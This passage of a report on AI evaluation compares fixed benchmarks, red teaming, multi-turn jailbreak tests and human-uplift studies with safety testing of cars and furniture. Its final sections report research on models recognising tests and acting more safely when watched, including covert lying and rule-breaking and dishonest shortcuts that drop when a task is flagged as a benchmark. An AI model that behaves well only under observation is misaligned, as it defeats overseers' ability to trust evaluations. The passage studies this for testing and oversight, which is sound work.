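The dresser standard shows why such records are useful, since nobody can now say how far commercial interests delayed its stricter tests. If the AI committee's minutes stay private, researchers in 2040 will have the same trouble. Experts may speak more frankly about their employers' products in a closed meeting, but the complaint is mainly a request for the experts' names and decisions, which a committee could publish without attributing every remark.

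The Commission has since proposed a wider reform. *The Brussels Times* reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* that the reform would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, add new transparency requirements, and let firms use interim documents to support conformity. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

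### International and American guidance

The ISO/IEC specification on testing AI systems, TS 42119-2, adapts the general international software testing standards to AI. A tester following it starts from the risks, decides which parts of the system to examine (the data, the model or the whole product), and then selects techniques. It helps organise the work but doesn't set a pass mark.

Other international documents describe techniques in detail. ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods. A formal method tries to prove that small changes to an input can't change the answer. For a classifier *f*, an input *x* and a permitted change of size ε, the tester wants to show that:

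*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε

If *x* is a photograph of a stop sign, ε might allow each pixel to become 2% lighter or darker. A successful proof covers every such picture, which no number of trial runs could do. But it covers only those pictures, so it doesn't apply when a branch half hides the sign, which changes many pixels by much more than 2%. The proof is still a static test because it concerns single inputs and single answers.

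The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on tests that come closer to use. It launched a programme called ARIA, for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, in 2024. ARIA examines each application in three ways:

- In model testing, evaluators check whether the application can do what its developer claims.
- In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make it break its rules.
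- In field testing, people use it much as an ordinary customer would.

The pilot used harmless tasks in place of serious ones. In one, a chatbot had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, much as a real system might have to protect confidential information. A model test might include a direct request for the ending. A red teamer can try flattery, a trick question or a change of subject, and adapt to each refusal. An ordinary user might extract the ending by accident during a friendly conversation, a failure that the first two tests are most likely to miss. Volunteers in a trial don't behave exactly like customers, but the design lets researchers compare the results of a fixed test with those of an interactive one on the same application. ARIA is a research programme, and American firms don't have to pass it before selling a product.

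In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, to record the settings, and to report statistical uncertainty with the score. Many published scores lack this last item. If a model answers 90% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is

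√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021

so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 86% to 94%, and a rival model that scored 92% may be no better. Good practice of this kind mainly helps with repeatability and reproducibility. The interval describes how the model would do on more questions of the same kind. It doesn't tell a buyer whether those questions resemble what her staff will ask. The guidance is voluntary, and it deals only with automated benchmarks, so evaluators need other methods for whatever a benchmark can't capture.

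### General-purpose models and Bench-2-CoP

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to Legal 500, these rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk" under the act, must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing.

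A voluntary code of practice sets out how a provider can meet these duties. It names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also lists possible test methods, including question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps a human user. The code also calls for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour, so signatories cannot rely on benchmarks alone.

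Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, asked how much of this the usual public benchmarks could cover. They chose five benchmarks that appeared in the public documents of five large developers and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. They then listed 13 capabilities (such as offensive hacking) and nine propensities (such as a tendency to make things up) from the code, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with any that it tested.

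To check the labels, human experts classified a sample of 597 questions. Agreement between the model and the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 would be perfect. The team then decided which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the four risks and added up the labels:

| Risk | Labels | Labels as a share of all questions | Largest component |
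|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Making things up (104,640) |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | Using capabilities harmfully (1,857) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment with human intent (813) |

No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. Five questions tested autonomy.

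Even the one high figure is misleading, as the team partly acknowledges. Wrong answers to exam questions counted as making something up, so history questions were treated as evidence about manipulation. Only 642 questions dealt with a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment were philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, which a model can know without behaving well. Without these, 31 labels remain for loss of control.

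The exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture. One question can carry several labels, so 88.2% is not the share of questions that concern manipulation. The count for MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, also looks wrong, because Prandi and colleagues list 115,700 questions and the test has 14,042. Their number is exactly the size of the standard public download, which includes 99,842 questions meant for training. If they used the whole download, about half of their corpus consists of questions that developers don't use to test models. This would inflate the figure for manipulation most. It wouldn't affect the zeros, because a topic missing from the larger set must also be missing from the smaller one.

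The check by human experts is also limited. If only five questions in the corpus test autonomy, a sample of 597 almost certainly contains none of them, so the good overall agreement doesn't show that the model labels such questions correctly. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for labelling errors to explain, which is plausible for benchmarks made up of general knowledge and reasoning questions.

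The choice of benchmarks matters more, because the team left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio, a set of biological-risk tests that their own review found OpenAI and Anthropic used. They acknowledge that developers have specialised evaluations done by outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, often confidentially. The study therefore shows that a developer who offered only these six benchmarks as evidence would have tested almost none of what the code is about, but it doesn't show that developers fail to test for weapons or loss of control. The team recommends a mixture of benchmarks, red teaming and monitoring, and new interactive environments for testing autonomous behaviour.

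More questions on the missing subjects would help only a little. Adding 1,000 multiple-choice questions about evading oversight would improve the coverage table, but they would test only what a model knows about evasion. To find out whether it evades oversight, evaluators have to give it a task, tools and a supervisor, and watch what it does.

### Rules for automated driving

Regulators have already written binding tests for one kind of AI system that acts in the world. UN Regulation 157, which governments adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane and their distance on motorways without the driver's attention. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised this to 130. A maker needs approval from a national authority, which relies on four kinds of evidence:

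1. Assessors audit the maker's safety management and its analysis of what could go wrong.
2. A test laboratory drives the car on a track, where other vehicles brake, cut in or stand still in its lane.
3. The laboratory carries out or witnesses a drive in real traffic.
4. After sale, the maker monitors safety-relevant incidents and reports critical ones to the authority.

The regulation also says when the car has failed. When another vehicle cuts in front, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment, in seconds, is more than

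*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs a distance of *v*²/(2 × 6) to lose that speed. It covers another 0.35*v* in the 0.35 seconds that the rule allows before braking takes full effect. Dividing the total distance by *v* gives the formula. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other vehicle at 30 km/h. The closing speed is 8.3 m/s, so the limit is about 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. The automated car must avoid a collision if the other vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead after at least 0.72 seconds of visible sideways movement, but a collision after a cut-in at 5 metres would not break this rule.

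This approach handles the conflict between realism and repeatability rather well. The formula fixes the criterion for every combination of speed and distance, and the laboratory may choose combinations that the maker hasn't seen. The regulation describes its list of track tests as a minimum. A maker can prepare only by building a car that brakes in time across the whole range, which is also what the public wants. Laboratories that choose different manoeuvres will still apply the same criterion for failure.

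In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles approved a much broader draft regulation, covering automated driving systems in general, and sent it to its parent body for a vote scheduled for June. The draft has the same mixture of audits, tests and reports from use. A safety case, the kind of structured argument that Waymo uses, is central to it because no list of manoeuvres could cover everything a robotaxi might have to do in a city.

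The comparison with the AI Act is a little unfair. Everyone agrees that a car shouldn't hit things, and instruments can measure whether it did, but people don't agree on what a program should do with an unusual job application. A car on a motorway also meets a narrower range of situations than a chatbot does. And the UN's real-traffic drive mainly reveals obvious problems, because it is far shorter than the hundreds of millions of miles that RAND calculated are needed to measure rare accidents. Still, several high-risk AI systems have tasks about as narrow as keeping a lane. A committee could write a similar criterion for an exam scorer, such as requiring that a pupil's mark not change by more than a set amount when an examiner corrects the spelling.

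### Searching for unknown scenarios

The UN's formula protects people only in situations that somebody thought of. ISO 21448, an international standard for cars, directly addresses the situations nobody thought of. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as designed and still miss a silver tanker against a bright sky.

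The standard divides the scenarios that a car might meet into four groups:

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car handles them | Engineers test them and improve the design |
| Unknown | Nobody needs to act | Engineers search for them |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known hazards, they can recreate the situation and check the car's response. For unknown ones, they need methods that can reveal situations they haven't thought of, such as long drives in varied traffic, random combinations of conditions in simulation, and analysis of incidents from cars already in use. Once engineers discover the tanker hazard, they treat it as known and give it its own test.

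Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, but it is possible to estimate how often they will occur. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen once / all events seen

If test drivers record 20,000 unusual events and 40 types of event occurred only once, about 40/20,000, or 0.2%, of future unusual events should be of a type that nobody has recorded. If that share stops falling as test mileage increases, the search for new types is not finished. The estimate assumes that future traffic resembles the traffic in the test, and it does not measure how dangerous the new events will be.

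Article 9 of the AI Act is weaker on this point. It requires providers to consider known or reasonably foreseeable risks before sale, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must consider other risks when post-market monitoring reveals them. A provider can therefore meet the pre-sale requirement without ever looking for unexpected failures, leaving customers to discover them. The code of practice for general-purpose models is closer to the car standard because it includes open-ended testing, but it doesn't cover ordinary high-risk systems, such as those that sort applications or score exams.

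### The case for specifying procedures

Many people who work on AI standards would reply that it is too early to specify tests. There is no agreed way to measure whether human oversight is effective or whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager. The AI Act tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that good ones do not yet exist. On this view, a standard should require a competent process for identifying risks, choosing suitable tests, recording the results and correcting what goes wrong. Firms can then adopt better tests as researchers invent them, without waiting years for a new edition of the standard.

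This argument is strong for general-purpose systems. The early drafts of the ship stability guidelines show what can happen when a committee writes criteria before the methods are ready. A poor numerical test could also do more harm in AI than in shipping, because a developer can train a model on a published benchmark in a few days, whereas a shipyard can't rebuild a hull to suit a formula. A procedure can also require steps that no single test includes, such as asking the people affected.

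An auditor who checks the procedures of the company with the job program learns that it chose a metric and a threshold in advance, ran the test and kept signed records. But she doesn't learn whether 90% agreement is good enough, whether the recruiters were right, or whether the program does as well with the applications that real customers receive. Two competing programs could both have certificates after entirely different tests, so a buyer could not use the certificates to choose between them. The procedure would work well in an honest and competent firm, but a careless firm could produce extensive records and still have a bad product.

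Some test methods are more mature than others. Accuracy on scanned documents is easy to measure, and so is the effect of spelling on an exam mark. A standard could prescribe tests for these and require only a procedure for properties that are harder to measure. This is difficult for horizontal standards, which apply across sectors, because a test that suits exams is useless for lifts. The more specific tests will probably have to come from standards for particular sectors.

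Regulators could also find out how well the procedures work without a new test. Article 15 requires a provider to declare its system's accuracy, and Article 72 requires it to collect data on performance in use. If the provider measures the same quantity both times, the difference is the gap between test and use. European regulators now calculate this gap for cars from their fuel meters. The act doesn't require providers to publish the difference. If they published it, a customer could see, for example, that a program with a declared accuracy of 94% achieved 86% in offices with many scanned applications, and the authorities could see which firms' tests had predicted performance well.

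## Experiments that compare fixed tests of AI models with interactive ones

Researchers can check whether a product performs differently in use than it does on a test before any customer relies on it. They give an AI model a fixed test, then change conditions such as how people access the model, whether it can search the web, whether the conversation continues after the first answer, or whether a person works with it. These experiments are easier to run on AI models than on cars or dressers, because the same model can answer a question thousands of times without wearing out.

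### The same questions in a chat window

Most benchmark scores come from an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends questions to another. Most people instead use a chat window, where the company adds its own instructions, filters and tools. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, an audit published in August 2026, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues checked whether the channel makes a difference.

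The researchers drew 401 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench. BBQ tests for social bias. One of its questions describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab on Uber and asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. SafetyBench covers seven areas of safety, and many of its questions need only a yes or no. The researchers put every question to GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people who used ChatGPT without logging in. They asked each question three times in each of four conditions, using both channels with web search on and off, and collected 4,812 responses within a week.

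| Share of answers that were correct | API, no search | Chat window, no search | API with search | Chat window with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search affected accuracy more than the channel did. It lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by as much as 8 percentage points. If a standard had set a pass mark of 85% on SafetyBench, this model would have passed without search and failed with it, regardless of the channel.

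The channel had a small effect. Without search, the share of correct answers on SafetyBench was 88.5% through the API and 85.9% in chat. Encarnación and colleagues overstate this difference in their audit when they write that a chat response was roughly half as likely to be correct as an API response. Their figure of 0.53 is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer on the same question. The difference on BBQ was about as large in percentage points, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

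Language models choose their words partly at random, so some answers change when a person repeats the question. This happened most on BBQ in the chat window with search, where at least one of the three runs differed from the others on 21% of the questions. To separate this noise from the effect of the channel, the team compared pairs of answers. On BBQ without search, two API runs disagreed 8.9% of the time and two chat runs 10%, while an API run and a chat run disagreed 13% of the time. In the other comparisons, answers from different channels also disagreed more often than answers from the same channel. The channel therefore has its own effect, but in the BBQ example, asking twice through the same channel produced on average nearly three quarters as much disagreement as switching channels.

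The explanations differed much more than the answers. On SafetyBench without search, 39.1% of API responses gave only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of chat responses. With search on, an average of only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both channels' answers. Two batches of API runs would presumably differ somewhat too, and the team didn't assess whether one channel's sources were better. A benchmark that scores only the chosen option doesn't measure the explanation or the sources, although a person who asks a chatbot about a health problem reads the explanation and may follow the links.

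The audit's conclusion about refusals needs more caution. The model refused only six times, on four BBQ questions, and it refused three of those questions in only one of three runs. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is "functionally useless" if people can get past it by resubmitting the question. Six refusals of questions about stereotypes can't show how the model treats dangerous requests. Still, if a model refuses a request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. A test that submits each request once and reports a 95% refusal rate doesn't measure the risk from repeated attempts.

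Encarnación and colleagues list further limits. They tested one model family in one week, and some of the questions had probably been in its training data. They used the chat window without an account, so the model had no information about the user. Both halves of the experiment were static tests, since each question stood alone and had a correct option. They cite an audit by Kirgis and colleagues that compared ChatGPT's two channels over longer conversations and found differences in how readily it contradicted users or told them what they wanted to hear.

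### What a refusal rate measures

Many safety tests count how many harmful requests a model refuses, and have no correct option for it to choose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, criticised this practice in *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026). The article gives recommendations based on the company's own experience and reports no new experiment, so it is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how large the problems are.

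Anthropic's main complaint about refusal rates is that a model can score well on them and still treat people badly. A model that refuses to discuss suicide at all gets a perfect score, but a person in danger may need sympathy and directions to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." In biology and computer security, the same question can come from a student or a criminal. Anthropic recommends that models help with the legitimate part of such a request and leave out operational details that could do harm.

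A simple improvement is to count harmless requests that a model refuses as well as harmful ones that it answers. Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound similar. One model refuses all 200. Another refuses 95 of the harmful requests and answers 90 of the harmless ones. A refusal rate ranks the first model higher, although nobody could use it. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for researchers applying for grants, Anthropic asks for this two-sided scoring. In December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that also rewards models for answering harmless requests. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks.

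Averaging the two counts gives an unnecessary refusal to explain a password the same weight as a useful answer about a weapon, so a standard would do better to set a separate limit for each count.

### Safety over a whole conversation

A test that counts both mistakes still consists of one message and one answer. Anthropic's other main criticism is that people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. The Indian newspaper Business Standard describes the article's example of a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks innocent, but together they amount to planning a romance scam. A tester who sent the questions separately might find nothing wrong with any of the answers.

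Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in the conversation. This rule is sensible because one dangerous answer can be enough to cause harm, but it makes the score depend heavily on the conversation's length. If a model has a 2% chance of going wrong at each turn, and the turns are independent, it fails about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones. In reality the turns aren't independent, and the risk may well rise as the simulated user learns what works. A pass rate therefore means little unless the standard also fixes the number of turns.

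In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco security researchers Conley and Chang (2026) tried to get commercial AI models to break their safety rules, using both single messages and conversations of several turns. The models ranked differently on the two tests. According to Cisco's summary, the attack success rates on the two tests differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models. Some models that resisted single messages well did considerably worse in conversation. But one model broke its rules in response to 34.05% of single messages and in only 7.89% of conversations, the lowest conversational rate of the 15.

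That result seems strange at first because, if each conversation had opened with one of the single messages and any bad answer had counted as a failure, the model could hardly have done better in conversation. The two tests must therefore have differed in more than length, probably in the requests or in how the testers made them. Cisco's numbers are good evidence that a model's single-message score is a poor guide to its conversational score, but they don't show that conversation itself makes models less safe. To test that, a researcher could take 200 harmful aims, put each into a single message in half of the runs, and spread the same content over five messages in the other half.

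Cisco sells security products, so it gains if customers think that published scores are inadequate. The finding that some models did better in conversation doesn't obviously serve that interest, which makes the comparison more believable. Cisco also reports that changing the settings within one model family could move the results by tens of percentage points, so a certificate that named only the model would be too vague for a buyer who uses settings other than those tested.

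### Testing a person and a model together

In all of these tests the user is a script, a program or a professional tester. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology want to measure what ordinary participants can achieve with a model's help. Their paper, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), deals with misuse, where the worry is that a model lets somebody do harm that they couldn't have done with a search engine. They point out that testers who try to break a model's safeguards usually stop once harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a person could have used the text or found the same thing online.

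Their proposal has three conditions:

- People do the task without AI, but with web search and other common tools.
- The model does the task without people.
- People do the task with the model, through the interface they would have in real use.

The uplift, *U*, is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. A value of 1 means the model adds nothing. A second ratio, *S*, is the performance of people with the model divided by that of the people alone or the model alone, whichever is better. A value above 1 means the combination does better than either alone.

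The same design would work for ordinary products. Suppose a recruiter working alone makes the right decision on 88% of job applications, and a sorting program does so on 94%. When they work together, the recruiter corrects half of the program's mistakes but also overrules it in 5% of the cases where it was right. Together they are right on

0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 92.3%

of applications. *U* is 92.3/88, or 1.05, so the program helps the recruiter a little. But *S* is 92.3/94, or 0.98, so the recruiter makes the program slightly worse. The program's own score of 94% reveals neither fact. For a high-risk system under the AI Act, which a person has to be able to oversee, the combined figure is arguably the one that matters to applicants.

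Measuring it costs far more than running a benchmark, mostly because of the people. Vaccaro and colleagues want a study to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be worrying, since missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. (Psychologists often accept 80%.) If a share *p*₁ of people succeed without the model and *p*₂ with it, the number needed in each group is roughly

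*n* = 13 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where the 13 comes from the 95% chance of detection and the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 10% to 50%, an uplift of five, a study needs only about 28 people per group. To detect a rise from 10% to 20% it needs about 325 per group, or 650 people. If each of them works for four hours at $25 an hour, participants alone cost $65,000. Planning, running and analysing such a study can take months, by which time the developer may have released a new version.

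Dangerous tasks are also harder to study, because researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. They have to substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills, and it may be a poor guide to the real one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if it predicts performance on similar tasks with an *R*² above 0.25, meaning it explains more than a quarter of the variation. That seems a low threshold for a safety decision, since it leaves up to three quarters unexplained.

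The ratio is also unreliable when hardly anyone succeeds without help. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite *U*, where nobody succeeds alone and somebody succeeds with the model, as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But if 100 people fail alone and one of 100 succeeds with the model, *U* is infinite and the difference could easily be luck. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 failures out of 100 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Researchers should publish the two success rates as well as the ratio.

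### What fixed tests still do well

A developer who changes a model every few weeks needs a test that runs overnight and gives comparable results each time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company keeps fixed sets of tasks for known failures, such as getting round a restriction or misleading the user, and runs them on each new generation of models to see whether an old problem has returned. To find unfamiliar failures, the company gives AI "auditor" agents a lot of computing power and lets them change the task and adapt to what the tested model does. When the auditors find a failure that the fixed tests missed, staff check it and build a new fixed test for it. Carmakers treat newly discovered traffic hazards in much the same way.

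Fixed tests can also improve without becoming interactive. Anthropic recommends fresh and varied questions that a model can't recognise from its training data. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes the same pass mark harder or easier to reach. A laboratory can correct for this by running an old model on both sets. If the old model scores 88% on the old set and 83% on the new one, the new set is probably about five points harder, and a new model's 85% on it is roughly equivalent to 90% on the old set.

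A third improvement is to state what the test doesn't cover. In a benchmark report, the testers could write that they used the API without search, sent one message at a time and scored only the chosen option. This takes almost no effort, and a company that plans to switch search on would know that the score might not apply to its product.

Interactive tests also have weaknesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, on tests that cover a whole system, or several systems working together, instead of a single model. Each step adds sources of variation to the result. "It's a mess," she said. Answers within a conversation also depend on one another, so 500 answers from fifty ten-turn conversations provide much less information than 500 independent answers would.

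Long conversations also need somebody to mark them, and testers increasingly use another AI model. Anthropic warns that such judges can overlook harmful content, prefer longer answers and favour models from their own developer. Even a fairly good judge can distort the result when failures are rare. Suppose a model really fails in 2% of conversations, and the judge catches 80% of these failures but wrongly flags 5% of the good conversations. The judge then reports a failure rate of

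0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%

and three quarters of the flagged conversations are false alarms. If human experts first mark a sample, the laboratory can estimate the judge's two error rates and work backwards to the 2%. The correction becomes unreliable if the judge makes different mistakes with a new model, so the experts would have to repeat their check.

The simulated user has the same role as the dummy in the crash test that Chrysler and Ford challenged in court in 1972, and it raises the same problem. If laboratories may build their own, some products that pass with a naive simulated user in one laboratory will fail with a cunning one in another. A standards body could supply every laboratory with the same frozen program, which would make results much easier to reproduce. But developers would then train their models against that program unless laboratories kept the scenarios secret,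 and even then a model might detect that it was probably in a test. A shared program could also be wrong about people in the same way every time. To check this, researchers would have to give real users the same tasks and see whether they and the simulated users fail in the same places.

### Turning an experiment into a pass mark

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Steph Batalis (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests treating safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. The audit of ChatGPT and Cisco's comparison support the limited claim that a conformity test's result can depend on the channel, the settings, web search and the kind of conversation. One clear example is enough to show that this problem exists. A certificate should therefore list the conditions under which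 the product passed.

These studies can't show how many dangerous products a static test lets through, because none of them followed a certified product into use or counted injuries. CPSC was able to compare dressers that had tipped over with those on sale and see how many of each passed the old test. Nobody can yet do this for high-risk systems under the AI Act, because providers don't have to complete the act's conformity assessment until December 2027. Until records exist that allow such a comparison, experiments can show that a fixed test misses a behaviour, but researchers can only guess at the resulting harm.

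Regulators could still use experiments with people to improve a cheap test, as CPSC did when it turned measurements of climbing children into a threshold for a motionless dresser. Vaccaro and colleagues propose something similar. Researchers would run human trials on several models and then fit an equation that predicts uplift from ordinary benchmark scores:

*U* ≈ β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + βₙ*B*ₙ

Each *B* is a score on one benchmark, and each β is how much a change in that score alters the predicted uplift. For a minor new version, the developer would run the benchmarks and hold another human trial only if the predicted uplift crossed a set limit.

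The comparison with dressers is only partly encouraging. The effect of a child's weight on a drawer follows from mechanics, which doesn't change, but the equation for AI has to be based on past models. Each expensive trial of a model adds only one data point, and with eight models and five benchmarks, an equation can fit the data well by chance. New models will often score higher than any in the data, and the equation is least reliable at those scores. Developers who know which benchmarks count can also raise or lower a model's scores without changing what it lets people do.

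Vaccaro and colleagues would also keep some human trials as spot checks. Choosing these at random would be wise, because researchers who tested people only when the benchmarks predicted a high uplift would miss models whose danger the benchmarks had underestimated.

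## Comparisons of AI models under evaluation and in production

A dresser doesn't get steadier because somebody is testing it. An AI model may behave differently in a test, since tests often contain odd details that ordinary requests lack, and a capable model can pick up on them. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. (The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious.)

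Models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report lists this among the notable developments since January 2025 and adds that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. In December 2026 OpenAI described how the problem grows as models improve. Newer models are better at spotting inconsistent tool replies, made-up data and obstacles that look designed to test something, so a test setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify.

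Recognising a test doesn't by itself make the result wrong. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it takes the situation for a test. A rough formula shows how awareness and invariance combine:

gap due to awareness = (*a* − *b*) × *d*

Here *a* is the share of tests that the model recognises, *b* is the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests, and *d* is the change in its success rate when it infers that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 70% of tests, mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, and behaves safely 20 percentage points more often when it infers that it is being tested. Its test score will be (0.7 − 0.1) × 20 = 12 percentage points too high. If *d* is zero, the test result is valid even if the model recognises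 every test. Most published figures are estimates of *a*, although *d* matters just as much.

### How researchers measure it

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall. It scored 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out several steps. Two human reviewers scored 0.996 on those tasks, so the tests were evidently not hard to spot.

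Asking a model directly whether it is being tested measures what it can recognise when prompted. The question itself can suggest a test, and some models treated it as a clue. All nine models also answered "test" too often. A model that calls every conversation a test would identify every test correctly, so a recognition rate for tests means little without the corresponding rate for real conversations.

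Researchers can avoid prompting the model by counting how often it mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before answering. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) said that his organisation, Apollo Research, first noticed such spontaneous remarks in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 1 or 2% of cases. The share later reached 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Part of this large rise could reflect a greater tendency to put such thoughts into words.

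The bigger weakness is that a model can act on a cue without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no stated awareness of being tested in most of the open-weight models it surveyed, so it examined the models' internal activity instead. At Anthropic, according to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each safety-audit transcript, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

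This method comes closer to measuring an effect, but cheema complains that Anthropic's report gives neither the effect's size nor its direction. The omission is serious because the audit was too favourable if awareness made the model more careful in those 43% of transcripts, and too harsh if it made the model more reckless.

To estimate *d*, researchers have to change the cues and see whether the behaviour changes. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in a 2025 study of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which they had trained to follow a written rule against covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that, across 26 kinds of test, covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the training also made the models' remarks about tests more explicit.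 Covert actions increased when the researchers removed those remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested.

Changing the cues is also a problem because a new cue usually changes more than one thing. Researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow, and told them either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports that the models followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told of monitoring. Mentioning monitoring may also serve as a reminder that the rule is important, much as a sign about cameras reminds people that stealing is illegal.

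*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a task tempted models to take a dishonest shortcut. Adding one line, which said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line revealed that the task was a test and also hinted at what the test measured.

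### OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use

On 3 November 2026, OpenAI published *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study of long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do about it. The study compared how often six models made the right decision in a safety test about respecting warnings with how often the same models did so in production, meaning real use. The production cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

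Nobody had set the same task in evaluation and in production, so the researchers matched tasks by the kind of decision the model had to make. They define the gap as the difference between a model's performance in the evaluation and its performance on production decisions that test "a comparable distinction". For example, a test in which a file warns the agent not to change a database might be matched with real sessions in which a programmer's notes contained a similar warning. The researchers acknowledge that this matching is approximate, and it is looser than measuring the same car's NOx emissions in the laboratory and on the road.

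Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models had lower success rates in the evaluation than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models stated that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of evaluation cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of production cases.

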